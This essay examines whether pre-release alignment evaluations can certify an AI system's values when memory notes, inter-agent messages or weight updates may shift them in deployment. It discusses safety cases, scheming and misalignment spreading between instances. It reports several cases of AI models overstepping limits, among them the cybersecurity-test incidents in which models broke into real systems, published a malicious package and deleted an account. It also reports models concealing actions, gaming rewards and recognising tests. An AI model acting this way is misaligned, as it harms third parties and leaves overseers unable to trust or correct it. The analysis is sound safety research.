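# Can evaluations before release certify an AI system's values if one experience might overturn them?

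## What is tested before release, and what can change afterwards

Companies that develop large language models test each new model before they release it. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Others measure how it tends to behave, including whether it deceives the people it works for, sabotages a task or takes access that nobody gave it. Developers use the behavioural results to argue that a model has acceptable values, meaning lasting tendencies to pursue some outcomes and avoid others, and is therefore safe to deploy. But the model is then used for months, and the argument fails if something in that time changes its values or brings out values that the tests did not detect.

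Suppose a developer tests a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands, for several weeks and finds no tendency to sabotage code or conceal mistakes. A software firm then uses the agent on one codebase for six months. The agent keeps notes on the project and loads them every time it starts. Other agents send it messages about bugs. An impatient engineer tells it to stop asking before it deletes things, and it adds that to its notes. By the sixth month the model's weights are unchanged, but the agent works from a few hundred lines of text that did not exist during the tests, so the test results may no longer describe it.

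### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

A language model computes its output from its input using billions of numerical parameters, called weights. During training, the developer adjusts the weights, first so that the model predicts text well and later so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The developer then freezes the weights, evaluators test the model, and the developer serves copies of it until a successor is ready. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and identifies freezing as the step that people overlook. Because the weights stay fixed, the model that a government institute tests in March is the same one that people use in June. The test results stay valid until the next update, when evaluators can repeat the tests.

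Frozen weights make a snapshot evaluation, a test at one moment whose result people apply to later use, look sufficient. As the engineer Gabe Goodhart put it in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." The paperwork depends on frozen weights too. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that keep learning after release, lists what a released model file accumulates: a benchmark report, a review by a red team (people who attack the system on purpose), integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. Each applies to one specific set of stored numbers, so if the numbers change, the documents no longer describe the file in use. The paper calls this "loss of certification" and ranks it as a greater drawback of continued learning than computing time.

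A model's behaviour can still change after its weights are frozen. A model computes p(y | x, θ), the probability of each possible output y given the weights θ and everything in its input x. Freezing fixes θ, but deployment supplies values of x that the evaluators did not try, and an agent's x now includes far more than a user's question. Behaviour depends on the deployed state, which is the weights, prompts, memory, tools and current context together. Two copies with identical weights can be in very different deployed states, and a test result strictly applies only to states like those the evaluators set up.

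### How one event can alter behaviour

After release, a single experience can reach the agent as an input, a stored memory, a message from another instance (another running copy of a model) or an update to its weights.

An input is anything that enters the context window, the text a model processes at one time, such as a user's request, a web page or the output of a command. It changes x but not θ, and its direct effect ends when the context does. Every session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins with a fresh context window, according to its documentation. But sessions are getting longer. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI announced agents called Dots. According to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), they keep pursuing a user's goals between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. When a session outgrows the window, an agent may write a summary and continue from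 that. *When Memories Get Good* treats such a summary as equivalent to a memory, since in both cases the model compresses information and passes it to a future instance.

A stored memory is text outside the model that the software loads into later contexts. As before, θ does not change, but the change to x now recurs in each session. Claude Code has instruction files, which people write, and notes, which Claude writes from its users' corrections and preferences. Note-taking is on by default in local sessions. At the start of each conversation, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever comes first. It deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar feature in Codex, the company's coding agent, that the user must switch on.

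An AI agent can become more skilled by keeping notes, even while its model's weights stay frozen. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with an external memory that stored verdicts on its past attempts and corrections that arrived afterwards. With the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed store of documents. The paper also reports success on 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. These are gains in ability rather than changes in values, but they show that a model's behavior can change over time without any change to its weights.

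A note can also be applied in a situation very different from the one that produced it. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a set of plain-language skills as it repairs programs. A shared memory may put a rule the agent learned from errors at boundary conditions into the prompt for a task about ordering. An operator can test each new rule on the current kind of task and rerun the earlier kinds, but cannot test it on kinds that have yet to arrive.

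A message from another instance enters the context like any other input, but its sender may have the same weights and different notes and history. Messages can therefore pass on something one instance encountered to others that never encountered it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature in which one session leads, its teammates work in separate context windows, and each agent receives messages through a mailbox file. The feature is experimental and off by default. When the session ends, the program deletes the team's configuration directory but keeps the task list, so a message does not last long unless its recipient does something lasting with it, such as writing a note.

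A weight update changes θ itself, so it affects every later session of every user whom the company serves from the new version, and users have no file they could open and delete. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, describes reversibility as the advantage of external memory, because an operator can correct or remove an item without retraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares making the same repair in the weights to brain surgery, because nobody knows how to remove one harmful pattern reliably. An operator who kept the old version can return to it, but loses everything the model has learned since. The weights also hold the model's safety training, which new training can overwrite, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

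### Which systems learn through their weights

Continual learning, in the strict sense, means that a model's weights keep changing in response to what it encounters in use. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that this had not arrived at scale for frontier models, the most capable ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from the same month, reported that developers freeze a frontier model's weights once they deploy it, and that Claude's apparent memory is a separate database it consults. That summer, Dwarkesh Patel still complained in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the laboratories throw away what their models could learn in deployment. As of November 2026, Claude Code's documentation lists only files as a way to carry knowledge from one session to the next. The largest general-purpose models still appear to be trained first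 and then deployed with fixed weights.

The main exception is Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people using the current version, turns their responses into reward signals, computes new weights, runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. Cursor had already done much the same with Tab, its model for predicting a programmer's next edit, and called the practice unusual because most providers release a new model only every few months.

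Even Composer does not change in response to a single user. Each version is tested before release and stays frozen while in service, and one conversation is a tiny fraction of the billions of tokens used in training. The cycle follows the old sequence but takes only five hours, which limits the depth of testing because some behavioural tests take several weeks. Composer did pick up unwanted habits. Jackson and colleagues report that it learned to issue broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those attempts and so never penalised them. At another point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring and responded to by changing the reward.

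Other companies now sell continual learning as a service. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, runs a platform that automatically retrains open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on feedback from use. Its customers include Nvidia and Harvey, and Harvey uses the platform to teach models contract analysis.

It is unclear whether the large developers will follow. Some expect context windows to grow until an agent can learn a whole job within one session. Patel thinks that this cannot scale and that the learning has to go back into the weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* identifies trust as the obstacle, because teams will want answers on poisoned data, regression testing, audit and rollback before they let a deployed model alter itself. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) experimentally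 compares updates to context and to weights under one protocol. *RADE* recommends putting new information into memory first and moving only what proves stable into the weights, less often and with tests around each update. Under that plan, a note from a single bad experience could become part of the model's weights months later.

### Sharp shifts and drift

Observers infer a system's values from its behaviour or its internal states. The word "values" doesn't imply consciousness, and "goals" would do as well. The important part of the definition is "lasting". If an agent skips a safety check because it has read a message that the check is broken, its behaviour has changed, but its values have shifted only if it keeps skipping such checks once the message is gone.

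Memory makes it harder to say whether an AI system's values have changed. Suppose the coding agent now deletes files without asking, only because of the note it wrote after the engineer's outburst. If the same weights are loaded without the note, the agent asks first again. Judged by its weights, the model has the same values as before, but the deployed system's values have changed for as long as the note stays. Users deal with the deployed system, so its values are the ones that matter for safety, though anyone who wants to undo the change has to know which part of the system holds it.

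An AI system's values may shift sharply after one event or drift gradually. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines drift in a coding assistant whose weights update as it serves users. When it refuses a request, people push back, saying they are security professionals who need the help for a penetration test. Some are telling the truth, and others are annoyed developers. Over thousands of exchanges, the assistant learns that pushback usually comes from legitimate users, and it becomes less likely to refuse, even though nobody has attacked it. Repeated testing would have a fair chance of catching this drift partway through, but a sharp shift could happen the day after a test and do its damage before the next one.

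### What an alignment assessment examines

Developers look for bad values by running an alignment assessment, which typically draws on simulated scenarios, records of real usage and the model's internal states. In a simulated scenario, evaluators invent a situation and watch what the model does. For example, the model might have access to the files of a company whose managers plan to replace the model. Evaluators can make the situation as extreme as they like because nothing in it is real, but the model may detect that it is simulated and behave differently as a result.

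Real use reveals cases that nobody thought to invent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal computations represent. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, discusses using such methods to detect misalignment, with a red team or other evidence to support their accuracy.

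The alignment assessment is only one part of a developer's larger argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. It bases this claim on the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, work with deliberately adversarial training processes, and a review of how the company trained the models in question. Anthropic deals separately with context-dependent misalignment, which is bad behaviour that a model shows only in certain situations that testing may not include. It argues that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards are likely to limit it. The limitations it lists include the possibility that such misalignment is harder to find than it expects, and that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

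Such judgements change with events. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released with the models on 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had increased the company's uncertainty. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

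### Safety cases and the meaning of "certify"

Engineers in other industries call an argument of this sort a safety case. UK AISI defines it, following a Ministry of Defence standard, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to catastrophes caused by AI and sorts the possible arguments into four types: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

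In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried and nobody restrained it. The usual evidence is that the system fails a set of stand-in tasks even after evaluators have trained it to pass them. In a control argument, the developer accepts that an unrestrained system might succeed, and relies on restrictions and monitoring that the system could not evade. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but claims that it will not, because it behaves as intended across a wide range of conditions. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly this order as systems become more capable.

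The alignment argument, that a system is safe because it would not try to cause the harm, is a trustworthiness argument. Clymer and colleagues say it requires reliable evaluations in a wide variety of circumstances and grounds for thinking that the good behaviour will continue throughout deployment. Snapshot evaluations can meet the first requirement, but the persistence assumption, that the behaviour will continue, needs other support. Inability arguments make a similar assumption, since a system might acquire the missing skill during deployment.

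Their definition of a safety case also gives "certify" a workable meaning. The developer must put the probability of catastrophe below a threshold, such as 0.1%, for a specified deployment setting and window. Extending the window requires another assessment. A certificate would then have this form: with probability at least 1 − ε, system S in setting E will not cause harm H during period T, where ε is the threshold (0.001 in this example).

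For the coding agent, the certificate would have to define S by more than the model's name. It would also need to specify whether note-taking is on, who may write to the memory, which other agents can send messages and how often the weights change, because each of these can move the deployed state away from the tested one. Anthropic's system cards rate misalignment risk as "low" and give no expiry date for that rating, although the company publishes a new risk report every three to six months, which works somewhat like one. Clymer and colleagues would go further by having auditors keep checking a safety case after approval and letting them revoke the certificate as soon as new evidence undermines the case.

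## The argument from a passed evaluation to safe deployment

An alignment assessment takes a few weeks before release, while a certificate has to cover the months afterwards. A developer who wants to get from one to the other by way of the model's values needs something like this argument:

1. If the system had dangerous values, the tests would have revealed them.
2. The tests revealed none.
3. The values that the system has at release will persist throughout deployment.
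4. So the system will not attempt the harm.

Premises 1 and 2 imply only that the system had no dangerous values when evaluators tested it. Extending that conclusion to the following months requires premise 3, the persistence assumption. The argument also assumes that a system attempts serious harm only if its values are bad, which leaves out honest mistakes.

The argument can fail at either stage. Let q be the probability that a system that passed the tests had dangerous values at release, and r the probability that a system released without such values acquires them before the certificate expires. The probability that the system has dangerous values at some time before then is q + (1 − q)r. Better tests reduce q, but even a perfect test of the values at release does not change r.

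Suppose the coding agent that spends six months on one firm's codebase has a constant chance h of a harmful value shift each week. Over 26 weeks, r = 1 − (1 − h)^26, so keeping r below 0.1% requires h to be below about one in 26,000. To be 95% confident of that, evaluators would have to observe about 78,000 independent agent-weeks without a shift, by the statistical rule of three. Tests on a few agents cannot provide that much evidence, but a company with thousands of agents in internal use might be able to.

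Developers have put most of their effort into premise 1. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of work inside an AI company, which should be more revealing than artificial puzzles. But a model that recognised the test and could hide its intentions would pass whatever its values were, so developers also argue that their models could not keep up this pretence. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment. The first of the eight claims in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round oversight on purpose. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that reconstructs the August argument claim by claim, treats this as the most important of the eight, because many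 of the others treat a lack of evidence for a problem as evidence that there is none.

An argument that a model is aligned because it passed an evaluation relies on the model being unable to deceive its evaluators, which may not hold for a more capable model. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, reports that Google's new model is much more aware of evaluations and that the effect on the results is unclear.

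### Whether a safety case can rest on alignment

Developers often leave the persistence assumption unstated. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, state it openly. They study scheming, by which they mean an AI system's covert and strategic pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend, and they divide the risk into three factors:

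P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

An alignment argument is meant to show that the middle factor is small. Balesni and colleagues define this factor over the model's whole lifecycle, so it covers a model that starts to scheme in its sixth month. They say every alignment argument assumes that "the alignment properties will remain effective throughout deployment".

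The dangers they list under this assumption all concern the weights: fine-tuning (further training) by the developer or a user, theft, and tampering. But elsewhere in the paper they widen the term "scheming" to include a model that begins to scheme because of what it learns from its input during deployment (in-context learning). For tests that use honeypots, which are staged opportunities for a model to misbehave, they also require the pressure towards situations that induce scheming to be much weaker in deployment than in the honeypots. Users must have no incentive to look for such situations, and no other process may favour misaligned goals.

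That condition is hard to meet for an agent that keeps notes. The impatient engineer has no interest in misaligned goals but wants a faster agent, and so will keep the notes that speed it up and delete those that slow it down, regardless of how they affect its caution.

Balesni and colleagues concluded that a safety case could not, at that time, rest mainly on alignment arguments. They saw little agreement on how to make a strong alignment argument, or on whether anyone could; they did not give doubts about whether a model's values would last as their reason. They would still use an alignment argument as additional support. In their worked example, a hypothetical agent prepares training data for other models, and a test with 1,000 honeypots adds some reassurance to a case that depends on monitoring and other controls.

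Practice since then has been mixed. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* keeps to the older view. Its safety case for Gemini models relies on their inability to scheme rather than on any good intentions. The evidence comes from tests of whether a model can work out its own circumstances and get around oversight.

Anthropic gives alignment more weight. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview considers six pathways by which the model could contribute to serious harm. For each pathway, it rates how much assurance comes from the model's likely lack of propensity, meaning that the model probably would not try, and how much comes from other factors such as monitoring.

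| Pathway | Likely lack of propensity | Strongest other factor |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread deliberate underperformance on safety research | Moderate | Moderate: people check the model's work |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Moderate | Moderate: monitoring |
| Hidden weaknesses in code, to help future misaligned models | Moderate | Moderate: monitoring, other security |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Weak |
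| Copying itself out and operating on its own | Moderate | Moderate: limited stakes |
| Running persistently inside the company without authorisation | Weak, but moderate for harmful use | Weak |

For data poisoning and unauthorised internal running, then, the only assurance above "weak" comes from the model's values. Anthropic relies on those values more than Balesni and colleagues thought safe in 2024, although it claims no more than moderate confidence. It seems to do so because it has few alternatives. It acknowledges that Mythos Preview has the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions, and that limited access alone cannot rule out any of the six pathways. Clymer and colleagues predicted roughly this order of events, with developers turning to arguments from trustworthiness as arguments from inability fail. This shift does not mean that anyone has settled how to make a strong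 alignment argument.

### The inference about Claude Mythos Preview

In section 6 of the update, Anthropic combines its evidence into one judgement of the model's values. It starts from a moderately strong prior belief that its training process would not produce coherent misaligned goals, meaning misaligned goals that a model would pursue consistently across situations. Its checks on the training tasks and data give this belief some support.

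The alignment assessment found one worrying behaviour. Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get past a technical obstacle, even where this could do damage. In less than 0.0002% of its outputs, it was also dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice. Anthropic considered the behaviour typically consistent with trying to complete assigned tasks, and found no evidence of a hidden goal.

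Anthropic found nothing worse, which leaves three possibilities. The model may have no unknown propensities that would raise the risk, it may have some and have hidden them, or it may have some that the assessment failed to elicit often or clearly enough to detect. Anthropic thinks the model probably didn't hide any, because the model lacked the skill to keep secrets and disguise its reasoning across all the settings in the assessment. Anthropic takes the third possibility more seriously, since no assessment can cover every situation, but it expects that data from real internal use considerably reduced that risk. It concludes with moderate confidence that the model has no such propensities.

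The list is a complete description of the model at the time of the assessment, but it does not explicitly include propensities that the system acquires later, for example in its tenth week of use.

Anthropic could reply that a model with fixed weights never acquires a new propensity. If ten particular weeks of notes and messages would lead the model to sabotage its work, then the weights already had a propensity to sabotage under those conditions when they were tested, and the assessment failed to elicit it. Part of section 6 fits this reading, because the main remaining risk Anthropic identifies there is a change in how its staff use the model, such as heavy use of a new scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) that brings out behaviour nobody has seen before.

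The reply works, but it makes persistence true by definition, so the whole burden of proof falls on premise 1. The tests would now have to cover histories as well as situations. If each week brought one of 20 kinds of event, ten weeks would allow about ten trillion different histories. The reply fails for a system whose weights change in use, since the new weights may have propensities that the tested ones did not.

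Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticises Anthropic for implicitly treating the model's motivations at the start of deployment as representative of the whole deployment. An AI might start out largely benign, adopt a misaligned goal in a rare situation that arises only in real use, and pass it to other instances. Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment, where many instances work against their developer. It also thinks this outcome is quite unlikely with current models, which are poor at stealth and long-term planning.

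Anthropic addresses this problem in section 5.5.3 of the update, which explains why it would be hard for misaligned objectives to spread between instances unnoticed. Redwood Research largely agrees with this analysis but objects that the later sections never use it. The verdict in section 6 indeed doesn't mention it. Redwood asks Anthropic to add a separate risk pathway for spread between instances and to discuss, in the overall alignment assessment, how stable the model's motivations are over the deployment.

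A cross-reference to section 5.5.3 would not be enough, because that section supports a different premise. Its argument allows one instance's values to change, as long as the change does not reach many others before someone notices. This premise is easier to defend than persistence but supports a weaker conclusion. A developer could infer that widespread harmful attempts are unlikely, but a single instance might still make one. Anthropic therefore limits the benefit to attacks that take days and damage that the company can repair.

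### Reasons to expect values to persist

The simplest argument that a model's values persist after testing is that its weights stay fixed. Any change must then come from text in the context or from interference with the software that runs the model, so an operator can restore the tested system by removing the cause. Balesni and colleagues add that the most worrying scheming would probably involve goals that stay consistent across interactions because the weights encode them. Less consistent scheming would be limited to particular deployments and easier to deal with.

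This is a good reason to expect most changes to be reversible, but a weaker reason to expect few changes. Reversibility also helps only if somebody notices that the system has changed. Redwood Research considers the objection that current models keep no state of their own, and answers that tampering with prompts or with the servers running the model might be enough to alter many instances.

A second defence, the continuity argument, draws on experience with earlier models. Anthropic believes that its models up to Opus 4.6 lacked the ability to hide coherent misaligned goals across heavy use, some of it in high-stakes situations. If any of them had pursued such goals, warning signs should have appeared after release, and none did. Anthropic infers that its way of developing models tends not to produce dangerous goals, at least in broadly similar models.

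This record is better evidence that values persist than another round of tests would be, because it comes from actual deployments. If values had often shifted in use, someone would probably have noticed.

The inference depends on the next model resembling the earlier ones. Anthropic gives it less weight for Mythos Preview than before because the jump in capabilities from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. A more capable model might conceal what a weaker one would have revealed, which makes a clean record weaker evidence. It might also be able to do things that no earlier model could, such as altering the memory files of other instances. Redwood Research stresses this second effect. It expects better planning, reliability, hacking and stealth to drive the spread of misalignment, so as those abilities improve, a developer cannot keep citing the lack of past failures as its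 main evidence.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) had already limited such reasoning. It focused on Claude Opus 4 but set conditions under which its analysis would also cover later models with similar capabilities and risks. Opus 4.1 met those conditions, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. To make the analysis applicable to other models, Anthropic left out most of what it had learned from Opus 4 after deployment, which is the most direct evidence on whether a model's values persist.

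The strength of the evidence also depends on the unit counted. Millions of sessions without a shift would be strong evidence about the next session of the same model in similar use. But a sceptic may worry about something that affects a whole model, in which case each model is only one observation. If ten earlier models had shown no shift, and the next were a random draw from the same population, the probability that it would shift could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The true figure may be far lower, but ten models are too few to establish that.

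Redwood Research interprets the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often referred to itself as "MechaHitler" on X as a case of a character trait spreading during deployment. This behavior was easy to spot, unlike the covert misalignment that worries Redwood most, but it makes it harder to claim that traits never spread this way.

Data from pilot use reduces some of these doubts because it comes from the model in question. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before releasing it to a small set of outside customers, and it included data from this pilot in its alignment assessment. The company expects the pilot work to have included opportunities relevant to all six pathways, so a tendency to exploit them had a good chance of appearing. A pilot is also a short deployment with real users and interruptions, so this data comes closer to testing persistence than any other evidence Anthropic cites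 for this model.

But a pilot can test persistence only for about as long as it lasts. An agent's behavior with two weeks of notes may not predict its behavior with six months of them, and staff may give the model larger tasks after a successful pilot. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might consider ambitious strategies only when it is clearly at work in the real world, with more computing power and more ways to gain influence. Deployment is therefore likely to resemble the pilot most closely at the start, and less as people find new uses for the model. A developer could slow this change by restricting deployment to the kinds of work in the pilot, but that would make the model less useful.

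The last defence comes from the theory of rational agents. An agent that wants some outcome can foresee that it would stop working towards that outcome if its goals changed, so it has a reason to protect its present goals. On this view, a capable model with good values at release should resist instructions, notes or messages that would corrupt those values, and greater capability should help it do so.

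The reasoning applies best to an agent with definite long-term goals that can tell when something threatens them. It is doubtful how well current models fit that description. Mythos Preview's known misbehaviour looked like an excessive drive to finish the task at hand, and a model of that kind may have little reason to protect what it will value next month. The coding agent would have no reason to resist writing down that it should stop asking before it deletes files, because it would treat the note as a record of a user's preference. Developers also want to be able to correct their models, so they cannot simply train a model to defend its values against every change. The model would have to accept authorised corrections and resist other changes, and a gradual change made by legitimate users would be hard to classify as either.

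The same protection also preserves bad goals. Redwood Research describes ambitious long-term goals as "sticky", because an instance that holds one has a reason to pass it on so that more labour goes towards it. Suppose good values turn bad at rate a, and bad values turn good at rate b. In the long run, the system has bad values for a fraction a/(a + b) of the time. If goal protection halves both rates, the fraction stays the same, although the system takes longer to reach it. If the protection works mainly for ambitious bad goals, b falls by a larger proportion than a, and the fraction rises. The defence succeeds only if good values are better protected than bad ones, and a developer would need evidence of that for the particular model. Redwood Research lists giving models a more stable character as a possible remedy, so it treats stability as something developers still have to achieve.

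### Persistence in later risk reports

Redwood Research compared the companies' documents and found that only Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview explicitly discussed misalignment spreading during a particular model's deployment. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's for Grok 4.1 contained no substantive analysis of loss-of-control risk. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 also lacked such an analysis, though it gave considerably more relevant evidence, for instance on monitoring. Meta's report on Muse Spark reached an overall assessment of that risk but did not mention misalignment spreading.

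Google has since published far more. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a holistic assessment of loss-of-control risks, with a section on its key assumptions, and a separate alignment assessment that covers cheating and overreach. Listing the assumptions in one place lets outsiders ask whether each will still hold after six months of use.

Anthropic's August report covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that the company uses only internally. It increases the number of pathways from six to eight. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the two additions as undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. Spread between instances, the pathway that Redwood had asked for, is not among the eight. METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section. *Review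 of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers could therefore examine Anthropic's reasoning but had no independent evidence of how the models behaved over time.

In its August argument, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. Its eight main claims concern the models' covert capabilities, how likely unknown pervasive misalignment is, how much harm to expect from the other two kinds, whether the company would mitigate that harm, whether its list of threats is sufficient, and deliberate tampering. The eight do not include a claim that values persist. Misalignment that one instance picks up in use would presumably count as context-dependent,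 and Anthropic argues that the expected harm from that kind is low.

Misalignment that began in one instance and spread to most of the others would be harder to classify, because it would have become pervasive. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic claims only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* concludes that the company relies more on pervasive misalignment being unlikely than on containing it.

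Anthropic considers pervasive misalignment unlikely partly because of its review of how it trained the models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* paraphrases this as a claim that models are highly unlikely to misbehave in deployment if they did not do so in training, which would come close to claiming that good behavior persists after release. Anthropic's own heading calls it only "somewhat unlikely" that the training processes produced unknown pervasive misalignment. Apart from experience with earlier models, the company's grounds mainly concern what training produced and what the assessment found, so they are much weaker evidence against misalignment that becomes pervasive only after release.

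## Values that a test missed and values that changed later

If a model passes every test and then behaves badly in its third month of use, it may have had the bad tendency at release without any test triggering it, or it may have acquired the tendency from something that happened in use. Wider testing before release can find a tendency that is already there, but the developer has to test again later to catch an acquired one, or restrict what can alter the system to prevent it.

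### Two models and one event

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, pass the same tests, and for nine weeks both report their mistakes. In the tenth week, each accidentally deletes a customer's records. Their manager is furious, and both agents hide their errors from him for the rest of that session. The operator then clears both contexts and gives each agent an ordinary task. Agent A reports its mistakes again, but Agent B keeps hiding them because its software used the session to update its weights.

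Agent A has context-dependent misalignment. Its released weights already made it hide errors whenever an accident and an angry manager came together, and a tester who had staged that scene would have seen it. Clearing the context removes the scene but not the tendency, so agent A will probably hide its errors the next time somebody shouts at it. Agent B has undergone a value shift. The released version would have reported its mistakes in every ordinary session the testers ran.

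Clearing the context therefore helps to locate a change, but good behaviour afterwards does not make the agent safe. A better check is to replay the whole history on the exact version that the evaluators tested. If that version misbehaves where the deployed system did, the tests missed something. If it behaves well there, something has changed since the tests, and the operator can look for the change in the notes, tools or weights.

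### Whether a frozen model's values can change

Anthropic could argue that a model with fixed weights never acquires a new propensity. If so, agent A always had the propensity to hide errors from angry managers, and it seemed to change only because its testers didn't know this. This view has a practical advantage, since it implies that anyone with a copy of the weights could in principle discover every bad tendency in advance.

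But the same reasoning would imply that people never change. If physics fixes how a person's brain would respond to every possible sequence of events, someone whose experiences lead them to lose their faith at forty was always disposed to lose it after those experiences. People still call this a change because the person now acts differently in the same situations. A running agent can likewise respond differently to the same request in week ten than in week one.

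Both views are partly right, because whether a test before release could have found the behaviour depends on the weights, while what the agent does at a given time after release depends on its deployed state. Agent A's concealment ended with the session, so it was not a value shift. It would have become one if the agent had written itself a lasting note to hide errors from the manager.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses the human version of this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. Having a first child can be both. People deciding whether to have one cannot rely only on their present preferences, because those may change once they become parents. Evaluators face a similar problem when they use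 a model's behavior before an event to predict its behavior afterward.

A developer testing a model is in a better position than a person deciding whether to have a child. The developer can put a copy of the frozen model through an event, record the effect and discard the copy, but a parent cannot go back. Paul's difficulty is also about knowing what an experience will be like, whereas the developer only needs to know what the model will do. However, the developer can only test events that someone has thought of.

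### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

The best-documented case of a missed tendency is a set of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic published an alignment assessment of them in September 2026. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve secret information (the flag) from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In the three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July, the models lacked the usual safeguards against misuse but had their normal safety training.

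Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, under a name that a user at the fictional target was due to install. It needed an email address to register. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors, who install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the vendor's live database.

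An internal research model of similar ability lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, concluded that the internet it could reach was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. In one of those runs it deleted a user's account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It then broke into a third party's machine.

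In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet was simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote, and it identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it pursues its task despite possible harm. Nathan Calvin, a critic, complains that Anthropic also blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress and later walked the letter back. His list of complaints is reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

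The misconfiguration can only be part of the explanation, although an isolated network would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate test in which UK AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there too.

### Evidence from replayed transcripts

Anthropic investigated the first three incidents by resampling. Researchers cut a transcript partway through, edited what the model had seen, and ran the same model from there to see whether it acted differently. Like the check on agents A and B, this method keeps the weights the same and varies the history.

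The preceding context greatly affected how Mythos 5 interpreted evidence. When researchers showed each result from the incident to a fresh instance without that context, the fresh instances judged 79% of the results likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

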